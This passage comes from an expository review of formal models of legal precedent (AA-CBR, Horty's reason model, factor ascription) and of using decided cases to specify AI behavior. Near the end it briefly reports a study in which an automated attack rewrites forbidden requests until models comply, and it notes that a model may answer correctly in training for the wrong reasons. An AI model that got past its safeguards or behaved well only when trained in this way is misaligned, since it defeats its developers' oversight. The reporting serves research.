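Paulino-Passos and Toni fix this by replacing each precedent with one copy for each subset of the losing side's factors. The precedent c1 becomes four cases, and a precedent with ten factors for the loser would become 1,024. They offer the method as an illustration and acknowledge that it does not scale.

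### What the default decides

Suppose that one plaintiff won a case whose only factor was the defendant's deception, and another lost a case whose only factor was that the product was reverse engineerable. A new case has both factors. The result model leaves it undecided, because each side can point to a factor that was absent from the other side's precedent. AA-CBR decides it, but the winner depends on the default:

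- If the default is a win for the defendant, the deception case attacks it. The defendant's precedent cannot answer, because it does not contain deception plus something else. The plaintiff wins.
- If the default is a win for the plaintiff, the reverse engineering case attacks it in the same way, and the defendant wins.

Čyras and colleagues give this example in abstract form and conclude that the burden of proof falls on whoever defends the default. Normally, the side with a legal presumption should win when the precedents are evenly balanced, as in Prakken and Sartor's dialogue game, but here it loses.

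When no precedent applies, AA-CBR returns the default outcome. Its answer can therefore mean that the applicable precedents agree, that they conflict, or that there are none. A precedent is nearest if it applies to the new case and no other applicable precedent is more specific. If all the nearest precedents agree, the default makes no difference.

A program could report which of these situations applies. In *Evaluating Novel Arguments in Case Models*, Fungwacharakorn, Paulino-Passos and colleagues propose a stricter test for situations that go beyond the recorded ones. An answer passes only if it agrees with every conclusion that the case base supports without exception for less specific situations. They see a parallel with the result model's distinction between forced and undecided outcomes.

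Gould and colleagues settle some conflicts by ranking the features. In their example, the default outcome is poor health. One past patient exercised, ate well and was in good health, while another had an infection and was in poor health. AA-CBR predicts good health for a new patient with all three features. If a doctor ranks infection above exercise and diet, the infection case attacks the other case, and the prediction becomes poor health.

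### The order of two trials

Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that AA-CBR lacks cautious monotonicity, the property that adding a conclusion a system already draws does not change its other conclusions. A verdict that merely follows the precedents can therefore change the outcomes of other cases, though one would expect it to leave the law as it was.

Their counterexample has four precedents. Courts convicted one defendant of homicide and another of defamation. They acquitted a third, who had killed in self-defense, and a fourth, whose defamatory statement was true. Two more defendants are each accused of both crimes:

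- Ann killed in self-defense, but her defamatory statement was false. AA-CBR predicts a conviction, because nothing answers the defamation precedent.
- Ben killed in self-defense, and his statement was true. AA-CBR predicts an acquittal.

If a court first convicts Ann, as predicted, her case joins the graph. It has all the features of the self-defense acquittal plus defamation, so it attacks that acquittal. The homicide conviction now stands against Ben, and AA-CBR predicts that he is guilty, although he has a defense to both charges. (The names are added here.)

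The same thing happened when Paulino-Passos and Toni used 32 real trade secret cases as precedents for two invented disputes, the second of which had one more factor for the defendant. AA-CBR predicted a win for the plaintiff in the first and for the defendant in the second. Once they added the first prediction to the case base, the second also went to the plaintiff. A lawyer representing both plaintiffs could therefore win both cases by having the first decided first. In Horty's reason model, following a precedent may force an outcome that was previously undecided, but it does not reverse one that was already forced.

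Their remedy, cumulative AA-CBR, goes through the precedents from least to most specific and adds each one only if the graph built so far would get it wrong. The graph already predicts Ann's conviction, so the method leaves her case out and Ben goes free.

This procedure also handles noise, meaning cases with identical features and opposite outcomes. If the records contain one conviction and one acquittal for homicide with no other facts, the two attack each other and neither enters the grounded set. The default of "not guilty" stays out too, so ordinary AA-CBR convicts without accepting any precedent for conviction. The cumulative version keeps only the conviction, because the default gets that case wrong, so it also convicts, but on the basis of a precedent. However, it would do the same if a hundred identical defendants had been acquitted and one convicted, because it does not count repetitions.

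### Accuracy on real data

Most datasets contain numbers such as age, which AA-CBR cannot compare by checking for extra features. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) train a decision tree, then use its questions as features, such as whether a person is 21 or younger. The tree so determines which precedents are relevant to a new case. They tested this method on the COMPAS records of who reoffended and on 2,000 cases from the fictional hospital benefit.

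The table compares their results with those from two later studies. The last column gives the strongest conventional method in each comparison.

| Task | Plain AA-CBR | Extended AA-CBR | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66.3% | 66.3% (cumulative) | 67.5% (decision tree) |
| Hospital benefit | 99.5% | 99.6% (cumulative) | 99.6% (decision tree) |
| Brain tumor progression | 72% | 78% (ranked features) | 72% (decision tree) |
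| Poisonous mushrooms | 48% | 98% (gradual) | 99% (neural network) |
| Brain tumor grade | 67% | 86% (gradual) | 85% (neural network) |
| Breast cancer | | 95% (gradual) | 98% (neural network) |
| Iris species | | 97% (gradual) | 97% (neural network) |

For the first two tasks, Paulino-Passos and Toni removed noise beforehand by giving each group of identical cases its most common outcome. This worked much better than cumulative AA-CBR's own treatment of noise, which averaged only 83 percent on the hospital benefit.

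The near-perfect scores on the benefit do not show that the model learned the rule. The printed dispute tree uses five features, but not distance or patient type, the two conditions that interact. A model can apparently score over 99 percent on these 2,000 cases without using either condition.

The figures for tumor progression come from Gould and colleagues, who used activity data from wrist sensors and patients' answers to questionnaires. Ranking the sensor data above the answers raised accuracy from 72 to 78 percent and the share of progressing tumors detected from 64 to 79 percent. Adding each patient's history of progression brought accuracy to 80 percent, compared with 75 percent for a decision tree with the same information.

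Plain AA-CBR's very poor result on the mushroom data is probably due to the encoding. Each mushroom has one value per attribute, such as one cap color, so no mushroom can have all of another's features plus extra ones. A precedent therefore applies only to an identical mushroom, so nearly every new mushroom gets the default outcome. The reported precision and recall are what one would expect from a program that put every mushroom in the same class.

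*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould and Toni, 2025) presents gradual AA-CBR, which avoids this problem. It learns from the data how strongly cases attack each other, lets cases with the same outcome support each other, and replaces the single default with one starting argument per class. Its results came close to those of a simple neural network on all four of the paper's datasets, but these were the best results observed. Training worked from 79 percent of the random starting points on the iris data, 16 percent on breast cancer and 11 percent on tumor grade.

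Three other papers from 2025 extend the method. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* adds support between cases but keeps yes-or-no attacks. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* combines AA-CBR with a neural network that picks out the objects in an image. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* uses language models to conduct the dispute over raw case descriptions.

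### Is a dispute tree a good explanation?

A dispute tree reflects how AA-CBR reached its answer, whereas Prakken and Ratsma's method justifies the output of a separate classifier. The tree can also help a user see what to change to get a different outcome. Čyras and colleagues describe Alice, who wants more than £900 for a small room with its own bathroom. Her tree includes a similar room with high-speed internet that fetched that much. That case is excluded only because her room lacks such a connection, which she can install.

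Bob's tree is less helpful. It gives him a reason to reconsider his price, but it doesn't show whether the price is too high or too low, because "outside range" covers both. In a variant of the example, an otherwise identical room next to a motorway falls within the range. Since a motorway lowers the rent, Bob was probably asking too little.

A tree may also include a precedent that shares no feature with the new case, merely so that the proponent can dismiss it, and there may be a separate tree for each such precedent. Čyras and colleagues therefore define lean explanations, which leave these precedents out.

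Paulino-Passos and Toni use size as a stand-in for how easy an explanation is to understand. On the COMPAS data, the whole graph built by cumulative AA-CBR had about 8 nodes on average, compared with 143 for the decision tree, although the decision trees varied enormously in size. The explanations of a single prediction were almost the same size, with an average of 6.1 nodes in cumulative AA-CBR's dispute tree and 6.2 in the path through the decision tree. Plain AA-CBR's dispute tree was larger, with an average of 11.9.

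Even at equal size, a dispute tree may be harder to read than a decision tree. A path through a decision tree lists conditions that the person meets, while a reader of Bob's tree has to work out that an attack on an attack on an attack leaves the default undefended. Only tests with readers could settle this, and both teams left such tests to future work. The question is more pressing for Gradual AA-CBR, because its graph includes every training case (364 for tumor grade) and the strength of each attack matters.

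## Who decides which factors are present

Every model so far starts from facts that somebody has already sorted into factors, dimensions or features. Bench-Capon and Atkinson divide deciding a case into four steps: accepting facts on the evidence, judging which factors are present in those facts, resolving the issues, and reaching an outcome. The second step is known as factor ascription, and they note that researchers in AI and law have paid less attention to it than to the others. HYPO partly automated this step, since users entered facts and the program determined which dimensions applied. In CATO, as Bench-Capon points out, only the analyst sees the facts, so the parties cannot argue about the point at which a factor begins to apply.

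### A password that decides the case

Suppose that a case base contains two trade secret precedents. In both, the defendant bribed an employee, the information was obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret. The plaintiff in Case A had taken security measures and won. The plaintiff in Case B had not, and lost. (Case B is the precedent c2 from the example for Horty's models, and Case A is invented.)

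A new dispute has the same bribe and the same two weaknesses. The company kept its designs on a shared drive behind a password that every employee knew, so it is unclear whether it took security measures.

| Factor | Favors | Case A | Case B | New case, password counts | New case, password does not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant bribed an employee | plaintiff | yes | yes | yes | yes |
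| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | | yes | |
| Information obtainable elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outcome | | plaintiff won | defendant won | plaintiff forced | defendant forced |

The result model and the reason model agree on both columns. If the password counts, Case A forces a win for the plaintiff and Case B no longer applies; if it does not, Case B forces a win for the defendant and Case A no longer applies. A judge can therefore rule for either side without distinguishing or overruling a precedent. The models constrain how the judge weighs the factors, but the judge still has discretion in describing the facts.

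Whether the password counts depends on how CATO's security-measures factor is read. HYPO ranked security measures on an eight-point scale, and in Bench-Capon's comparison of the two programs, CATO's factor covers every point except the lowest, so the password probably counts. But Bench-Capon and Atkinson take the factor to mean adequate measures, which depends on what a court considers reasonable. They also allow for a neutral range in which neither side gets a factor, so under their reading the password may well not count.

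Old cases raise the same problem. Perhaps the plaintiff in Case B had a lock on its front door, and the analyst thought this too trivial to record. If another analyst records it as a security measure, Cases A and B have identical factors and opposite outcomes, and the case base is inconsistent.

### How broad a factor should be

Analysts also have to choose a level of abstraction. HYPO has a dimension for an employee who was paid to change employers, and the corresponding factor in CATO is bribery. The salaries and bonuses in the Motorola problem easily fit HYPO's description, but calling them bribes also requires judging why the hiring company paid so much.

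Broad factors let a precedent constrain more cases, but they treat different facts as the same. *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors*, by Gray, Šavelka and colleagues, studies whether police had enough suspicion to detain a driver until a drug-sniffing dog arrived. One of its factors, "legal indications of drug use", covers both a past drug conviction and an active arrest warrant. When cases are described using this factor, a ruling about a driver with a warrant also constrains decisions about drivers with a past conviction, even if the court would not have thought them alike.

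The choice of which factors to code sometimes depends on what coders can manage. In *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) had law students code judgments of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. Their model has 5 issues, 18 intermediate factors and 34 basic factors. A pilot showed that coding the basic factors would slow the students down severely, because they had to keep the whole model in mind. The issues were easy to code but too general to explain a decision on their own, so the students coded the intermediate factors.

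### What a blank means

A blank in a table of factors can mean that something did not happen or that the record doesn't mention it. For example, if a case lacks the factor for disclosure to outsiders, the plaintiff may have told no outsiders, or nobody may have asked about it.

Prakken examines whether this matters by turning blanks into factors for the other side. He proves that the conversion never changes which outcomes are forced in the result model, but can in the reason model. In the precedent c1, deception alone was enough for the plaintiff. If the next case differs only by a blank for security measures, c1 still forces a win for the plaintiff when the blank carries no information, but not when it counts as a factor for the defendant.

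CATO lists "no security measures" as a separate factor from "security measures". According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, it is rare for both a factor and its absence to be listed this way. Prakken reports that Rissland and Ashley would count the absence of a factor only if judges in some case had said that the absence favors the other side.

Coders can record the difference directly. Mumford and colleagues planned to use three labels: relevant and satisfied, relevant but not satisfied, and not relevant. To save time, however, they let a blank stand for "not relevant", so a factor that a student overlooked looks the same as one that had no bearing on the case.

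### Adding a factor to old cases

Lists of factors also grow. CATO's analysts covered many more cases than HYPO's, and 12 of their 26 factors have no counterpart among HYPO's dimensions. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024) points out that courts occasionally create new factors, while AI and law research usually assumes a fixed list.

Suppose courts start to hold it against plaintiffs that their staff could copy secret files to personal phones. An analyst adds this as a factor for the defendant but leaves the old cases as they are. Under the result model, this causes errors in both directions:

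- Some past plaintiffs may have won despite this weakness. Because the record doesn't show it, their cases no longer force a win for a new plaintiff who has the same weakness.
- Some past plaintiffs may have lost partly because of it. Their cases look as if the defendant won without this factor, so they force a defeat on new plaintiffs whose staff could not copy files.

Someone has to reread every old judgment to correct the record, and the judgments may not help, since nobody had a reason to mention phones. When the new factor is a combination of old ones, such as heat and rain, an analyst can fill it in from those.

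### Extracting factors from text

Coding cases by hand is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it since well before modern language models. In *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009) describe a program called SMILE, which looked for CATO's factors in short case summaries, and another called IBP, which used the factors SMILE found to predict outcomes. According to Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, IBP's accuracy fell from more than 90 percent with hand-coded factors to below 70 percent with SMILE's. IBP's method of prediction had not changed, so the drop came from the factors. Full judgments are harder to process than summaries because they are longer and the relevant facts are scattered through them.

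Gray and colleagues used 211 full opinions and 19 factors of suspicion that legal experts had drawn up. Six law students and a recent graduate marked the sentences that described each factor, with at least two coders for every opinion. Despite 10 to 15 hours of training, their agreement was only moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose from 0.54 in the first hundred cases to 0.60 in the second.

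The researchers then trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the corrected labels. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses a factor or labels one that isn't there. F1 ranged from 0.67 to 0.95 for factors with more than ten examples and was mostly zero for rare factors. The average weighted by label frequency was 0.98, but about 93 percent of the test labels were "no factor", and the average that gives every label equal weight was 0.63. One difficulty is that opinions describe the particular driver's nervousness and also comment on nervousness in general, often in similar wording. Only the descriptions of the driver show that the factor is present.

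In Mumford and colleagues' coding study, 27 students agreed on 90 percent of the labels, yet their kappa was also 0.57. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 76 percent agreement, presumably because most factors are irrelevant to most cases. The students read the part of each judgment in which the court explains its reasoning, so they were largely reporting how the court had described the facts. Gray and colleagues' coders also worked from court opinions. A judge with a new dispute has no such text, and people who have to describe raw facts might well agree less.

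Language models can also help draw up the list of factors. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* has a model propose factors and definitions from raw opinions, with a person involved. The resulting factors predicted outcomes moderately well, though not as well as those defined by experts.

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for CATO's factors inside three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes from the text. For all 26 factors, the classifiers detected almost perfectly whether a short passage contained the factor. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the result may reflect typical wording more than the legal concept. In the smallest model, the best single internal feature for "the information could be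 reverse engineered" was also the best one for "the defendant reverse engineered it", although these are legally different facts.

Other language models had written and labeled the passages, and a human check confirmed 217 of 220 labels. Coders of real opinions agree far less often, but the researchers kept a passage only if the labeling confirmed the factor it was meant to contain, which probably removed most of the borderline descriptions. In one of their examples, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive "with no access controls". A shared drive with a password that everyone knows would have been a harder test.

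### Arguing from coded cases

Even with correct factors, the language models of 2025 had trouble arguing from them. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested six models on invented pairs of cases, each case already coded with four CATO factors. The models had three tasks, with 253 pairs for each:

- List every difference that one could use to distinguish the precedent.
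- Given one such difference and the factor hierarchy, say whether a lawyer could emphasize it and whether the opponent could downplay it.
- List all the significant differences, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasize and the opponent cannot downplay.

All the models got every list of differences right. The five reasoning models scored between 65 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92 percent (GPT-5) on judging whether a lawyer could emphasize or downplay a difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored in between. The five reasoning models scored between 11 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 34 percent (Qwen3) on listing all the significant differences. The version of Qwen3 without reasoning scored 30 percent and 0 percent on these two tasks.

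The last task is harder partly because one mistake makes the whole list wrong, but this does not fully explain GPT-5's result. If it had judged each difference independently with 92 percent accuracy, it would have got even a list of eight, the longest possible, entirely right about half the time. Its actual score was no higher than Qwen3's 34 percent. The pairs for the last task may also have been harder, since the researchers tailored the pairs to each task.

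The models also wrote more reasoning when they were wrong. When asked about emphasizing and downplaying, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (chunks of text) for wrong answers and 3,081 for correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive reasoning. Harder problems could also cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes.

All six models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The tasks do not require a language model, since Zhang and colleagues computed the correct answers with an ordinary program. It makes sense to have a language model identify the factors and a program reason from them, as Mumford and colleagues' system for human rights cases does.

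### Leaving old cases uncoded

*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, from December 2025, codes only the new case and leaves past cases as ordinary text. Each past case has its own language model agent, which works in two steps:

1. It judges whether the new case's factors cover the situation in the past case. If they don't, the past case drops out.
2. If they do, it identifies which of those factors the past case contains.

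AA-CBR then builds its graph from the agents' answers and derives an outcome. When a new case introduces a new factor, the agents look for it in the old cases, so nobody has to recode them in advance. The owners of the past cases can also keep the full texts private.

The researchers tested this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, five for approval and five for rejection. Each test had ten past applications and five new ones. They compared the agents with a single prompt containing all the cases, and measured how often each method matched the answer AA-CBR would give with the correct factors. The agents did better only when the new application had many factors.

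A language model wrote the applications, and the researchers discarded any from which a model could not recover exactly the intended factors, so borderline descriptions were again mostly missing. Someone also still has to decide which factors are present in the new case. In the password example, that person decides whether the new plaintiff took security measures, and an agent then makes the same kind of judgment about the plaintiff in each old case. If the agent applies a stricter standard to the old cases, the comparison is unfair, and the final graph will not show this.

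### Precedents about descriptions

Bench-Capon and Atkinson offer a partial answer to this problem, which is that courts also decide whether factors are present, and those decisions can serve as precedents. In National Rejectors, the plaintiff had sent engineering drawings to about 100 customers and bidders without restricting their use, and the court treated this as disclosure to outsiders. If a later plaintiff sends drawings to 150 people on the same terms, the factor must be present too. This is a fortiori reasoning applied to the description of the facts. "Disclosed to outsiders" then works like an intermediate concept in the hierarchical models, with the number of recipients below it.

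The precedent does not settle whether 90 recipients are enough. A court may find that they are, since nothing in National Rejectors shows that 100 was the minimum.

Other factors depend on more than one quantity. A defendant who uses a stolen secret may save time, money or both, and these savings can amount to a competitive advantage. Bench-Capon and Atkinson imagine two precedents in which courts found one. The first defendant saved $500,000 and 8 months, and the second saved $100,000 and 24 months. They draw a straight line through these two points:

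4 × (money saved, in units of $100,000) + (months saved) = 28

A new defendant who saved $300,000 and 18 months scores 4 × 3 + 18 = 30, so the factor is present. One who saved $300,000 and 14 months scores 26, so it is absent. But they acknowledge that the threshold could be lowered to 26 without contradicting either precedent, which would make the factor present for both new defendants. A fortiori reasoning alone settles neither case, because both new defendants saved less money than the defendant in the first precedent and less time than the defendant in the second. The straight line adds an assumption about how much money a month is worth, and no court has made that comparison.

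Courts can use analogy to decide whether a factor without a natural scale is present. In Space Aero, the defendant had learned the secret as the plaintiff's employee, and this was enough to show that the defendant knew it was confidential. Bench-Capon and Atkinson ask whether the same is true of someone who worked for the plaintiff's subcontractor. A party opposing the analogy can reply that subcontractors change over time, or that their employees have no direct relationship with the owner of the secret. The precedent supports an argument by analogy, but a court could reasonably accept either side.

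The password falls between these examples. If a court has held that a password known to the whole staff is an adequate security measure, the factor must also apply to a company that gave its password to only half the staff. If the only precedent concerns a locked front door, someone first has to decide whether a shared password protects a secret at least as well as a lock does. Either way, the case base has to record the door, the password and who knew it, because a record that contains only the factor "security measures" cannot constrain how later courts apply that factor.

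## Examples of AI behavior treated as precedents

People often find it easier to agree on how a chatbot should answer a particular request than on a general rule. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed collecting decisions about particular requests and using them as precedents for AI systems. Most of these researchers borrow the idea of precedent from law but not the formal models of it, so they don't specify when an earlier decision dictates the outcome of a new case.

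### Collections of decided cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe how to build a collection of decided cases for one subject area. Their example is requests for legal advice, and the process has four steps:

1. They collected 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be.
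2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts affect how a chatbot should answer. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether minors play its games and whether its advertisers also collect data.
3. The language model GPT-4 wrote variants of a question by changing one of these facts. In one variant the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in another they share it with the company.
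4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful five kinds of answer would be, including a refusal, general advice, specific advice and a follow-up question.

The variants resemble HYPO's hypotheticals, and they could show which change in the facts makes people prefer a different answer. Feng and colleagues call the experts' facts "dimensions", but these have no direction. For example, if minors play the games, that could be a reason for caution or for more specific advice. Without a direction, no question is "at least as strong" as another, so a fortiori reasoning is impossible.

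Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions are a better guide than written rules. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments on three Reddit forums. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, matching the ratings of people with similar experience of online abuse. For each new item, a program retrieved the 15 most similar past items. Human participants or the language model GPT-4 Turbo marked which of these were relevant, and the new item received the most common decision among them. For comparison, other participants and the same model used the forum's rules or rating guidelines instead.

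The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with past cases than with rules.

| Group whose decisions were the standard | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets of them | 19.1 | 20.8 |

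The participants also made their own final decisions after reading the past cases. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on rules, so past cases helped there only when they determined the outcome. On r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, the free decisions were 20 points better than those based on rules. The human results rest on few cases, with only ten comments for r/Coronavirus.

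The precedents that Chen and Zhang call binding constrain decisions only loosely. Whoever marks a past case as relevant can see how it was decided and can set cases aside without giving a reason. A participant who wants to keep a comment is therefore free to mark only comments that the moderators kept. As with IBP, accuracy means agreement with the group's actual decisions, so good predictions do not show that the past cases required those decisions.

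*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues more broadly for bringing law into AI training. A judge finds patterns in past decisions and extends them to a new case, and a language model does something similar with its training data. When the patterns allow several answers, choosing between them requires something else, such as a principle or a value. The paper pairs Ronald Dworkin's theory, in which judges interpret the law in light of its principles, with Constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles. It pairs the case-based methods above with Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy.

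The comparison helps in working out how to combine rules and cases, but precedents and training data constrain in different ways. A precedent binds even a judge who would rather decide otherwise, and critics can show that she ignored it. Training data instead make some outputs more likely than others.

### Norms for a robot childminder

Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty propose using the reason model to give machines norms. In a 2022 paper they apply it to a childcare robot and to choosing who receives a donated organ. Thölke's 2024 TU Wien thesis, *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, outlines the system they have in mind. It would collect decisions by observing people, or use machine learning to extract them from documents. A reasoning program would then work out how these decisions constrain new ones.

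Canavotto describes the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances" in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a seminar report edited by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues. In Jack and Jo's household, the robot could start from Jo's decision about Emma. When Max's unfinished homework raises a question that this decision doesn't settle, the robot could ask a parent and record the answer. Neither parent has to write a complete set of rules in advance, and either can check a single recorded decision.

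Thölke sees this as a middle way between two existing approaches. Rules that people write by hand are transparent, but writing enough of them is impractical. Machine learning can acquire norms from large amounts of data, but it is hard to see what the system has learned. Thölke argues that the basic reason model is too simple for general use and sets four goals for a better one:

- It should describe situations in enough detail.
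- It should have a sensible and understandable standard for when a past case matters.
- It should allow more than two outcomes, because a machine that labels every option "bad" cannot choose the lesser evil.
- It should cope with conflicting precedents, since parents from different families will not agree about everything.

Collecting the cases may be the hardest part. A robot that watches Jo can see that she let Emma stay up, but not that her reason was Emma's age. Unless Jo explains her reason, the robot has only the facts and the outcome, so it can use only the result model. Sunstein points out that people often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the reason, so asking several people may not help.

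### Worked examples in developers' documents

AI companies already publish examples of how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these examples usually pair a good answer with a bad one, often for a hard request near a decision boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides a plan, while the bad one first raises ethical questions about the business.

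OpenAI compares the need for such guidance to a constitution's need for case law. But it uses the examples to illustrate principles and deliberately keeps their number small. To treat the tobacco example as a precedent, one would have to list its factors. Suppose the business's legality is a reason to simply help, and harm to customers' health is a reason not to. In the example, the first reason outweighs the second, so a brewery should get the same treatment. Whether a casino should too depends on whether the factor is "harms customers' health" or "harms customers".

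In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version of the spec, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the examples are often "most convenient world" cases, in which several considerations point to the same answer. Such examples make a principle easy to understand but do not show what should happen when considerations conflict.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts less weight on examples. Most of it concerns the "factors and priorities" that Anthropic wants its model Claude to weigh in making an overall judgment. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document to produce training data and to rank the model's responses. The constitution's vocabulary is close to Horty's, but in the reason model priorities come only from decided cases, so a list of factors without any decisions does not constrain any outcome.

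OpenAI also checks how well its test prompts cover the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents 596 prompts for 225 important clauses, or between two and three per clause, so each of these clauses is tested. This coverage does not show how many situations the clauses and examples settle, or whether any two of them contradict each other. Researchers can use the reason model to answer both questions for a set of examples if someone has described the examples with factors.

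### Requests for contact details

In this invented scenario, a developer wants to specify when an AI assistant should find someone's contact details for a user. The developer has six factors and, so far, two examples, E1 and E2.

| Factor | Favors | E1 (help) | E2 (refuse) | New request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1: the person is a public official | helping | | | |
| h2: the user has a work reason | helping | yes | yes | |
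| h3: the details are already published | helping | yes | | yes |
| a1: the user is angry at the person | refusing | | yes | yes |
| a2: the request is for a home address | refusing | yes | yes | |
| a3: the request covers many people | refusing | | | |
| Stated reason | | h3 | a1 | |

The six factors allow 2⁶ = 64 situations. Under the reason model, the two examples settle 16 of them:

- E1 forces the assistant to help if the details are published, the user is not angry and the request does not cover many people. The other three factors are free, which gives 2³ = 8 situations.
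- E2 forces a refusal if the user is angry, the person is not an official and the details are not published. This also leaves three factors free and gives 8 situations.

The two groups do not overlap, because E1 applies only to users who are not angry and E2 only to users who are. The result model, which does not use the stated reasons, would settle only 4 + 4 = 8 situations.

Neither example determines the response to the new request, in which an angry user wants published details. The user in E1 was not angry, and the details in E2 were not published. The developer might not notice this gap, since E1 seems to settle how to treat published details and E2 how to treat anger.

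Of the 48 undecided situations, 24 involve an angry user. In all of these, the person the user asks about is an official, the details are published, or both. A single example could settle all 24 by showing whether anger still outweighs these facts. The table compares this example with other possible third examples. Its last two columns show the outcome for an angry voter who wants a senator's published office number and for an angry user who wants an ex-partner's published home address.

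| Third example | Newly settled | Total | Voter | Ex-partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse because of anger (a1), despite h1, h2 and h3 | 24 | 40 | refuse | refuse |
| Refuse because of anger and a home address (a1 and a2), despite h1, h2 and h3 | 12 | 28 | undecided | refuse |
| Help because the details are published (h3), despite a1, a2 and a3 | 24 | 40 | help | help |
| Help because the details are published (h3), with nothing against it | 0 | 16 | undecided | undecided |

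The example in the first row forces a refusal whenever the user is angry, which covers 2⁵ = 32 situations. These include the 8 from E2, so adding the 8 from E1 gives a total of 40. In the second row, the combined reason covers 16 situations, 4 of which E2 had already settled. The examples in the first and third rows settle the same number of situations but have opposite outcomes, so the count can be used to choose which question is most worth answering but not to decide the answer.

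The developer may not like any of the options that settle the most new situations. Refusing because of anger alone would require the AI to withhold a senator's office number from a voter complaining about a vote. Helping because the details are published would require it to give an angry user an ex-partner's address. The example in the second row avoids both problems but settles only half as many new situations.

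The last row shows why easy examples add little. Its example does not commit the developer to anything new, because E1 already forces the assistant to help when the details are published and nothing counts against helping. Such an example may still be useful in training, where repetition can help.

Unlike a court, a developer can invent a suitable case instead of waiting for one. To settle as much as possible, the developer can write a request with one factor favoring the winning side and every factor favoring the other. This also leaves no doubt about the reason for the decision, because only one factor supports it. The risk is that such an example decides many requests the developer never considered. The developer can read through all of these requests if there are six factors, but would have to check a sample if there are thirty.

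Suppose the developer chooses the first row and, a month later, adds an example in which the assistant gives the angry voter the senator's number because the senator is an official and the number is published. The new example ranks official status and publication together above anger, and the earlier one ranks them below it, so the two contradict each other. A program can find this conflict before anyone trains a model on the examples. If the developer replaces the earlier example with the narrower one in the second row, the conflict disappears and the total is 28 + 2 = 30.

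If the developer keeps the first row instead, the 24 undecided situations all involve users who are not angry. In 16 of them the details are not published, and in the other 8 they are published but the request covers many people. The next example should therefore address one of these two cases rather than another angry user.

These calculations depend on the list of factors and on which side each one favors. Under E1, the assistant must give out a judge's published home address, because official status counts in the model as a reason to help. Many people would say that an official's home address needs more protection than other people's. To allow for this, the developer would have to add a separate factor for an official's home address. Someone also has to judge whether a user is angry or merely blunt, which is a problem of factor ascription.

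The example also has only two outcomes, but a real assistant has more options. It could give the voter the office number but not the home address, or ask the user why they want the details. Feng and colleagues' five kinds of answer are more realistic, but Horty's models would need an extension to handle them.

### Whether models follow decided cases

The calculations show what the examples commit the developer to, but a trained model may behave differently. Guo and Wolfe found that OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec on 72 to 89 percent of the prompts they tested. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the test, complied on 87 percent. OpenAI says such gaps can arise because training may lag behind changes to the document and cannot cover every situation, and because a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

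Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a language model makes the decisions that a set of examples forces under the reason model. Related experiments have had mixed results.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained small open models to handle dangerous requests, some on reasoning that cites detailed safety rules and others on reasoning from short rules and illustrative cases. They then tested the models with an automated attack that rewrites forbidden requests until the model complies. For LLaMA-3-8B, the attack succeeded 44 percent of the time before training, 38 percent after training with detailed rules and 30 percent after training with cases. For another small model, the success rates after the two kinds of training were almost the same, about 80 and 79 percent. The models trained with cases were also more helpful on harmless requests.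 But their training also used shorter rules, which may explain some of the improvement.

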